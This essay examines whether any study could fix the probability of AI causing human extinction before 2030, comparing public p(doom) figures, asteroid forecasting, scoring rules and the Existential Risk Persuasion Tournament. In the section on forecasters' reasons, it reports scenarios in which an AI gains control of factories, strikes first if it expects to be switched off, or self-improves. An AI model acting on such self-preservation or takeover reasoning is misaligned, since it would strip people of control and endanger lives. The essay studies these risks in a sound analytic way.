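# Could a scientific study establish the probability that AI wipes out humanity before 2030?

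## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human. Academic research on human extinction has grown over the past two decades, and researchers now consider AI a possible cause, along with asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed this research in *Extinction of the human species* and found the AI field divided. A growing number of its research leaders think superhuman AI could arrive within decades or even years, while many consider extinction highly unlikely.

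The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

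Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgement. The question is whether any scientific study could establish the probability more firmly. This is easiest to examine with a fixed event and deadline, which here are human extinction caused by AI and 1 January 2030. Some forecasters think careful methods already give a usable probability for questions like this. Critics reply that nobody can justify a specific number. A third group thinks analysis can put an upper limit on the risk, or split it into parts, but can't determine its size.

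### The event and the deadline

Extinction here means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that also includes any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Global catastrophe is wider still and has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. Loss of control over AI describes a possible cause rather than a death toll, and people could lose control of an AI system in 2029 and still be alive in 2030. Even careful work on extinction can use a slightly looser definition. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted any world population below 5,000 as extinction.

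The strict definition is hard to meet. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The deadline makes the definition even harder to meet, because the answer would be no if even a few doomed survivors were alive on 1 January 2030.

The question also needs a definition of "caused by AI." ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to catastrophe. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars. AI could speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Or people could lose control of a highly capable autonomous system whose goals do not match theirs, which is the scenario researchers discuss most and link most directly to extinction. But if a small group released a virus it could not have designed without an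 AI model, a narrow reading would attribute that to the group rather than to AI.

Forecasters disagree about whether other catastrophic risks can be separated from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Some thought AI was so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated non-AI dangers as independent. For a question about AI wiping out humanity, the broad reading seems better, which counts any extinction that would not have happened without AI. Researchers could defend a different rule, but they would have to state it before starting the study.

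Counting from December 2026, about 37 months remain.

### The figures in public use

People in the AI industry usually call their estimates p(doom), meaning a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, noted that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

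The best-known figure is from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Nobel prize in physics in 2024 for his work on AI. In December 2024 the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that he had raised his estimate from 10% to 10–20%. He told CNN, in a remark that Axios quoted, that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". He also used the words "wild guess" in an interview that Fortune covered, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* quoted him calling the range more of a "gut feeling". In September 2026 the BBC asked him about numbers like Hubinger's. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years* reported that he thought 10% not unreasonable and 1% very foolish, but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

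Others sound more certain. Nate Soares works at MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. He has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years are irresponsible and have no basis in science. The table lists the numbers people have given, who gave them and what each number refers to.

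| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | within three decades | Irish Examiner |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control away from people | none given | Fortune |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10–20% | catastrophic harm | none given | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton, September 2026 | about 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | NDTV |
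| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Soares | over 50% | humans no longer around | within a decade | Business Today |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | about 20% | "doom", undefined | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none given | Axios |
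| Huang | 0% | AI destroys the world | by 2030 | NDTV Profit |

Hinton has given the same 10–20% probability for three different events. Reading it as the chance of extinction by 2030 changes either the event or the date. This kind of mistake is easy to make. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's post correctly, but a few lines later changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

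Converting a ten-year probability into a three-year one requires an assumption about timing. If the chance over 120 months is 10% and the monthly risk stays constant, the first 37 months carry about 3%. The risk before 2030 could be close to zero if nearly all the danger comes from systems that arrive after 2030, or most of the 10% if the danger peaks in 2028. Hubinger's post gave no timing within the decade.

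Two forecasting projects estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one less severe than extinction. FRI asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The other project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Extinction would cross both thresholds, so a consistent forecaster has to give it a probability no higher than these, but the forecasts don't establish how much lower it should be. Only the XPT asked a large group of forecasters something close to the 2030 extinction question, and their answers were also judgements.

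### Where a probability can come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list the ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. The forecaster can count past cases, calculate from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

Car insurers estimate the chance of a crash by counting past crashes. If 40 of the 1,000 drivers in a town crashed last year, the insurer can use that 4% frequency as a base rate, meaning how often an event of that kind has happened in the past. The 1,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as comparable with the new one. The insurer could instead choose only the town's youngest drivers as the class, find 5 crashes among 100 of them, and estimate a new 19-year-old's risk at 5%. Narayanan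 and Kapoor suggest that accident estimates might vary by about 20% with the choice of data, which is tolerable for insurance, but they see no usable reference class for extinction by AI.

A model can give a probability for something that has never happened. The essay's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching his suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. If the man had been after something else, the two-thirds figure would have been worthless. Anyone can write down a model, so we should trust the probability it gives only to the extent that the model has passed tests.

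The remaining kind of probability is credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. Every figure in the table above is a credence. Credences can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. But measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and people disagree sharply about whether someone with a good record on rain or elections would also forecast extinction well.

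New evidence should change a probability from any of these sources, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 1 car in 100 has faulty brakes, and a warning light comes on in 90% of the faulty cars and 9% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 9, or 10. When the light comes on, the odds that the car has faulty brakes are multiplied by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%.

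The rule does not supply the starting probability. If only 1 car in 10,000 had faulty brakes, the same light would raise the probability of faulty brakes to only about 0.1%. A garage can find both the starting rate and the likelihood ratio by counting cars. Two people who watch an AI system misbehave have no such counts, so they can start with very different probabilities, disagree about the ratio, and still both apply the rule correctly. Someone who starts at exactly zero stays there regardless of the evidence, which is a good reason to read Huang's 0% as emphasis.

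### What "establish" demands

Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quoted Huang's complaint about Hinton's figure: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He is right about that, and the point applies to his own figure too. Whether a probability is scientific depends on how someone arrived at it. Other people must be able to repeat the method and get close to the same number from the same data, the study must state an error range, and there must be some way to check the method against outcomes.

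All of this is routine for the 1,000 drivers. A second analyst can recount the crashes. Forty in 1,000 gives a 95% error range of roughly 3% to 5%, and the estimate can be checked against next year's crashes. An error range is different from a spread of opinion. If ten experts give answers between 1% and 50%, the spread measures how much they disagree, and all ten could be too high or too low.

A study can test its forecasting method on many other events with known outcomes, provided that they resemble human extinction by AI closely enough for success to carry over. Philip Tetlock, known for studying forecasters, wants them to tie the event to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Even for ordinary events, a single outcome is little help in judging a forecast's accuracy. If a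 forecaster gives something a 10% chance and it does not happen, 5% and 20% would have looked about as good.

Usefulness is a weaker demand. A number is useful if people decide better with it than without it, and a rough guess can pass that test. Hinton defends his figure on these grounds. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reported that he told the Guardian in October 2026 that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. For that purpose, 5% would serve as well as 10%. But a government weighing the drawbacks of delaying AI against the danger might need to know which figure was right. Accuracy does not guarantee usefulness either. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether mainframes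 or laptops would supply it.

### Asteroid impact, a case that meets the standard

Astronomers establish probabilities for large asteroid impacts, a kind of disaster that no living person has seen. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, they have observed thousands of small impacts and use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. Astronomers have also traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than 1 km across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. If the risk is constant over time, the chance in a 37-month window is roughly 1 in 4 million.

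Astronomers calculate an orbit for a single asteroid. Each sighting rules out some of the paths the asteroid might be on. Astronomers then project the remaining paths forward to a given date to get a region of possible positions. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers.

This method made the news with the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose calculated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 rose from 1.2% to a peak of 3.1% on 18 February 2025. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) described that peak as the highest impact probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of its size or larger. New data lowered it to 1.5% on 19 February, 0.28% on 20 February and 0.005% by 23 February, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). The International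 Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (IAWN, 2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, with no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth can climb for weeks and then collapse even when the method is working properly. If the asteroid's possible positions form a strip 100 Earths long, each position equally likely, and Earth lies somewhere along it, the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the strip to 33 Earths and Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3%. Once further observations leave Earth off the strip, the chance drops to zero. NASA gave the same explanation in FOX Weather's *Why chances of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth just dropped by half* (2025). Scientific American recounted an earlier case, the asteroid Apophis, whose chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7% after its discovery in 2004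 and then went to zero.

The 2024 YR4 figures meet every criterion. NASA, the European Space Agency and the NEODyS service all calculated the probability, so other people could repeat the method. The region of possible positions is a stated range of error. The calculations could be checked before 2032, because each new observation showed whether the asteroid was where the calculated orbits placed it.

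However, the astronomers established only the probability of an impact. The probability of extinction also depends on how likely an impact is to kill everyone. Researchers disagree about that, and more telescope observations would not settle the disagreement. Ord considers the risk of extinction high for an asteroid 10 km across, and lower, though not zero, for one between 1 and 10 km. Other researchers think some human populations would survive even the larger impact.

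## The view that careful forecasting gives a usable probability

Some researchers think skilled human judgement can give a probability good enough to act on, even though no instrument can track AI the way telescopes track an asteroid. They include Tetlock and Ezra Karger, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and is research director of FRI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends their underlying assumption that an event that can happen only once can still have a probability.

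### Probabilities for one-off events

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander answers people who think probabilities belong only to well-behaved, repeatable processes. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a black ball is 60%, and anyone can check this by drawing many times, but nobody can rerun this century to count how often AI destroys humanity.

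A credence about a one-off event still has an exact meaning. If a woman says there is a 10% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050, we can offer her a choice between a ticket that pays £100 if they do and a ticket that pays £100 if she draws the only black ball from an urn of ten. If she doesn't care which ticket she gets, her credence is 10%. Her credences also have to be consistent. If she would pay £60 for a ticket on the landing and another £60 for a ticket against it, she would spend £120 to win £100 whatever happened. But 10% for and 90% against are consistent, and so are 1% and 99%, so consistency alone isn't enough to determine which she should believe.

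Alexander argues that a probability does not describe how much information its holder has, and doesn't have to. He is replying to the common complaint that giving an exact figure implies more knowledge than anyone has. Someone might give 50% to a coin landing heads and 50% to one stranger beating another at tennis, even though she knows much more about the coin. If she hears that one of the players is a professional, her estimate for the match might jump to 95%, while hardly anything she could learn about an ordinary coin would change her estimate for the coin. I think the reply is fair, but anyone who uses a figure for extinction also needs to know how easily new information would change it.

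The best evidence for this view comes from track records. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered government-funded tournaments on political and economic questions, most of them about events that could happen only once. His group found that training people in probability, having them work in teams and grouping the top 2% of forecasters together all improved calibration. Tetlock calls the most accurate participants superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that ordinary people had matched or perhaps beaten experts in some fields.

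Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, so a deadline three years away is only a little beyond their usual range. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, but thought their methods worthwhile even if the gains stopped at five years. Their rough guess was that after t years a forecast keeps a share d^√t of its short-term accuracy, where d lies between 0.75 and 0.9. That would leave about 61–83% after three years and 44–74% after eight, which is roughly the horizon of the XPT's 2022 forecasts for 2030. By this reasoning, a new tournament held today should do better than the XPT did. However, the formula doesn't account for how unfamiliar the event is.

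### The probabilities behind decisions

Forecasters also argue that people who decline to state a probability still act on one. Suppose a town can spend £1 million on a wall that would prevent £100 million of flood damage. The wall is worth its price only if the chance of a flood is above 1%, so whether the council builds it or refuses, it is acting as though the chance is on one side of that figure. Karger made the same point about AI to Rodriguez and Harris, saying that people at congressional hearings assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely state the probability they are assuming.

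In 2013, Tetlock tried to write a paper with Nassim Taleb, who is known for his work on rare and extreme events. Taleb favours making institutions strong enough to benefit from shocks or at least survive them, which he calls anti-fragility. Karger and colleagues write that the collaboration collapsed partly because Tetlock did not see this as a workable alternative to estimating probabilities. Protecting against every extreme event costs too much, so somebody has to choose which dangers to address first, and that choice depends on how likely they are.

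This argument can establish that a probability is above or below some threshold, but not what the probability is. A council that builds the wall might put the chance of a flood at 2% or at 50%, since either could be high enough to justify building it.

Giving probabilities as numbers also shows how much people disagree. Two people who both call extinction "unlikely" may think they agree when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in a million. Karger compares this with inflation, where economists have surveyed forecasters regularly since the 1960s and can see how expectations change. He accepts that experts and superforecasters might both be wrong about extinction. But their figures give other people a starting point and a way to state how far they disagree.

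### How scoring rules reward honest answers

Forecasters who want a prize or a reputation may have reasons to shade their answers, so a tournament needs a scoring rule that makes the honest answer the best one to give. Most forecasting tournaments have used the Brier rule. If f is the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, then in the version that Karger and colleagues use:

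Brier penalty = 2 × (1 − f)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 2 × 0.3², or 0.18, if it rains and 2 × 0.7², or 0.98, if it stays dry.

To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports r. By her own lights, there is a probability p that the event happens and costs her 2(1 − r)², and a probability 1 − p that it does not happen and costs her 2r². Her expected penalty is:

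p × 2(1 − r)² + (1 − p) × 2r² = 2(r − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The term 2p(1 − p) doesn't depend on her report, r, and the term 2(r − p)² is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting exactly what she believes. If she believes 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.18, while reporting 0% gives 0.20 and reporting 30% gives 0.26.

Without the squaring, the penalty would be 1 − f, and the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.1 + 0.8r. She would minimize it by reporting that the event is impossible (r = 0), even though she gives it a 10% chance.

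But the Brier rule gives almost no reason to think hard about very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 0.02% and another gives it 0.0001%. If it happens, their penalties are 1.9992 and 1.999996. If it doesn't, both penalties are below 0.0000001. For this reason Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule for extreme risks:

Logarithmic score = ln(f)

Under the logarithmic rule, 0 is the best score and more negative scores are worse. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.02% scores −8.5 and one who gave it 0.0001% scores −13.8. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe p and report r, the expected score is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only when r equals p. Anyone who gave zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no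 later success can make up for, whereas the Brier rule gives the same mistake a recoverable penalty of 2 points.

Some researchers want forecasting tournaments to penalize underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because an underestimate could be fatal. Karger and colleagues argue that this would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, and that readers could not tell the exaggeration from the belief. They would rather have forecasters report what they believe and let policymakers decide how much caution a given probability warrants.

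### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Both rules can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. For extinction, that could take decades, and if it happened, nobody would be left to award the prizes. Karger and colleagues address this with reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each forecaster for predicting the other team's median answer, so they can award the prizes within days.

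A prize for matching forecasts does not obviously reward the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. With no effort they would answer 0, with a quick search 100 million, and with serious modelling 500 million. If all three answer 0, none can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true at 100 million and 500 million.

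Two assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. Everyone must believe that at least one forecaster, say Anna, will do the serious work whatever the others do, and that people who do the work will arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the work themselves.

The paper also gives a more general model in which a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the average of the other forecasts, with weight π. Her best forecast is:

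α/(α + π) × her estimate of the truth + π/(α + π) × her estimate of the others' average

The model assumes that each person's evidence varies randomly around the truth. A person's best guess about the others' average is then also her best guess about the truth, so she reports what she believes, whatever the weights are. Raising the prize raises π, which makes it worthwhile for her to gather better evidence.

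The weak point is errors that people share. If everyone has read the same misleading article, it shifts the average in the same direction as each individual answer, and they can all score highly for agreeing on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree because they share a misconception. This could easily happen with AI extinction, where a few well-known estimates dominate the discussion. The XPT's background material quoted Toby Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI, and one participant suspected that others had treated it as the most pessimistic respectable answer and hesitated to go above it.

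Forecasters could also collude, make little effort, or assume that the other team is biased and copy its supposed bias. To discourage this, the organisers can keep the teams anonymous, require contributions and recruit forecasters who have reputations to protect. Someone who finds a brilliant but obscure article might also ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. But if the other team has 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

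Earlier experiments by Karger, Tetlock and others found that people predicting each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people predicting events directly. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the XPT's AI results with FRI, notes that this evidence comes from short-range questions and may not extend to long-range ones. She also writes that the XPT used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for years after 2030, which leaves out the forecast of extinction by 2030 that matters most here.

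### What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, in another summary written with FRI, counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They revised their forecasts and explanations over four stages as they worked with their teams, and each team wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the money was for persuading others, guessing other people's answers and correctly forecasting possible steps towards catastrophe, such as a limited nuclear exchange, rather than for predicting extinction.

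In the AI question, "by 2030" meant by the end of 2030, a year later than the deadline used here. The tournament also defined extinction more loosely, as a population below 5,000. Both differences should make the answers slightly higher than they would be for the strict question. The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when ranked by size. The "best predictors" are the 20% of each group with the highest reciprocal scores.

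| Group | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Best predictors among AI experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The superforecasters' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the experts' is one in 5,000. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 and 1.6 million expected deaths. The superforecasters thought extinction by 2030 was more likely to come from nuclear war, at 10 in a million, or from natural events such as asteroid impacts, at 4 in a million. For extinction by 2050, they considered AI more likely than either.

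The experts' median is about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The relative disagreement grows as the date gets nearer, although nearer dates are usually easier to forecast. The absolute gap shrinks from 2.6 percentage points for 2100 to 0.02 for 2030, and both medians are below 0.1% for 2030. But a reader who wants a specific probability still has to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 200. With a shorter deadline, forecasters have to estimate probabilities so small that nobody has much practice with them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and changing the wording alone can change the answers a great deal.

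There is some reason to prefer the lower figure, because people who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks. The five experts who were good at this put extinction by 2030 at 0.0003%, far closer to the superforecasters' figure than to that of their fellow experts. But five people is a very small sample. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters form a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may already know how the others think.

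The experts were not a representative group either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which extinction risk is a major concern. They also quoted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with.

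FRI reported that few people on either side changed their minds during four months of argument, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought because they had less reason to fear being proved wrong about distant events. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

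Participants gave more ordinary explanations for the lack of agreement. One said that replies to his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that most of the dozen people on his team were anonymous. McCluskey thought that having 59 questions left too little discussion of each. These complaints are plausible, but a later FRI project that gave a smaller group much more time also ended with little agreement.

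The groups did agree when they had past cases to count. Astral Codex Ten notes that both made reasonable forecasts of how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, and gave similar figures for global warming. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and after reading the results he was willing to lower it only to 20–25%, well above either group's figure for 2100. He is one of the strongest defenders of assigning probabilities to one-off events, and if he won't adopt the tournament's answer, the method has not yet produced a number that its own supporters feel bound to accept.

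### Why the median and the mean differ so much

Combining many forecasts into one figure requires another choice, such as whether to use the mean or the median. The highest superforecaster forecast for extinction by 2030, in the tournament's first stage, was 21.9%. If 87 people answered exactly zero and one answered 21.9%, the mean would still be about 0.25%, some 2,500 times the reported median of 0.0001%. That gap is much larger than the one between superforecasters and experts.

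There are reasons to use either the median or the mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, which is useful if they come from typing mistakes, carelessness or eccentric theories. The mean follows from treating every forecaster as equally likely to have the right probability. The outlying answer of 21.9% then has a 1 in 88 chance of being correct, which contributes 0.25 percentage points to the mean. Someone who gave that answer a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct would still get about 0.002% from it, more than twenty times the median.

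For most questions, the choice between median and mean matters little. If 87 people give a 40% chance of rain and one gives 90%, the median is 40% and the mean is 40.6%. For extinction by 2030, most answers are so close to zero that the mean depends almost entirely on a few pessimists, so the choice depends on how far to trust them. FRI was open about reporting medians, but another team with the same 88 answers could defend a number thousands of times higher.

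### The forecasters' reasons

Many of the arguments for a low figure, which Hadshar collected from the teams' rationales, were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that do not depend on the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI fighting humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to hunt down raccoons. Others expected armies to resist while an AI was still trying to gain control of factories and mines. These arguments are even stronger when extinction is defined strictly.

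Some forecasters doubted that AI would become powerful enough in time. They noted that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and that many experts thought larger versions of existing systems would not be enough. They also expected people to regulate AI, or to keep it away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious.

Forecasters who gave higher figures replied that an AI might not need to hunt anyone, because it could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else. One team imagined an AI that lowered oxygen levels to stop metal from rusting, and another imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. An AI might also attack first if it expected people to switch it off. The teams discussed engineered viruses, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Several suggested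 that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable, and one argued that a single careless developer would be enough.

These replies are more persuasive for 2100 than for 2030. Removing oxygen from the atmosphere or cooling the planet would require industry on an enormous scale, which an AI would first have to control. A forecaster who uses these arguments to support a high probability for 2030 has to assume that AI becomes vastly more capable within a few years and then acts on that scale almost at once. A virus would be quicker, but it would still have to reach the isolated groups that the more sceptical teams described.

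The superforecasters and experts disagreed about more than when powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

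### How much the forecasts have aged

Forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2030 was then 1%, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge of whether it had arrived. If extinction by AI requires AGI, their 0.0001% chance of extinction implies a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that AGI arriving by 2030 would also cause extinction by then. Someone who keeps the 1 in 10,000 but now puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% would get 0.005%, fifty times the original figure. This calculation gives only a rough idea of how much a change of view about timing could matter, because dividing medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid.

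Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most did not want to change their forecasts. By then the superforecasters already seemed to have missed on one AI question. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to a leak, GPT-4 cost $63 million. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the apparent miss does not settle which group to trust on extinction.

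FRI's 2026 survey is more recent, but its range of 0.08–1% by 2030 was for AI killing more than 10% of people. The XPT used the same death toll for its catastrophe question, and its AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030 while its superforecasters gave 0.01%. The experts' extinction figure was about 18 times lower than their catastrophe figure, and the superforecasters' was about 100 times lower. Turning the newer survey's range into an extinction forecast would therefore require choosing which group's ratio to use.

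The two groups agreed much more closely on what to do. Hadshar reports that FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second only when FRI asked them, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Tetlock and Karger can fairly count this as a sign that forecasters who disagree about a risk can still give useful advice. But the two groups gave the same advice about the extra money and researchers even though their probabilities for 2030 differed by a factor of 200, so that advice did not depend on knowing the probability.

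## The view that no specific number can be justified

The XPT's median forecasts for 2030 differed by a factor of 200, so it is fair to ask whether any of them has a sound basis. Some critics think none could. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, includes the claim that nobody can give a valid probability for AI doom because that would require past occurrences and a known mechanism. That rule is too strict, since it would also have prevented anyone in 1960 from giving odds on a Moon landing.

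Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower and harder to answer. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they largely agree with Alexander that a one-off event can have a probability. They call their argument empirical, saying that existing forecasts of extinction by AI are extremely unreliable and that nobody has justified them, though in theory this could change. They object only to using these forecasts in public policy, not to academics making them or companies acting on them.

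### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ask AI forecasters for evidence, just as listeners would if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Forecasters can try to support a probability by counting past cases, calculating from a model or appealing to their own judgement.

Counting past cases works well for coin tosses, fairly well for car crashes and less well for wars. The essay concedes that this is a matter of degree and that no reference class is uniquely correct. But the classes proposed for AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. The essay argues that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things forecasters are unsure about.

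Models work for asteroids because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on inventions and on the decisions of companies and governments, and there are no tested equations for those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that a brain performs a certain number of calculations and that the AI must perform about as many. Even if both assumptions are right, the result doesn't show how likely humans are to lose control of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds a model around the risk, calls putting numbers into it "a daunting task" and makes no predictions.

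That leaves judgement, where a forecaster can point to her track record without explaining her answer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her. They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In the XPT's rationales, they found speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, and hardly any quantitative models. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

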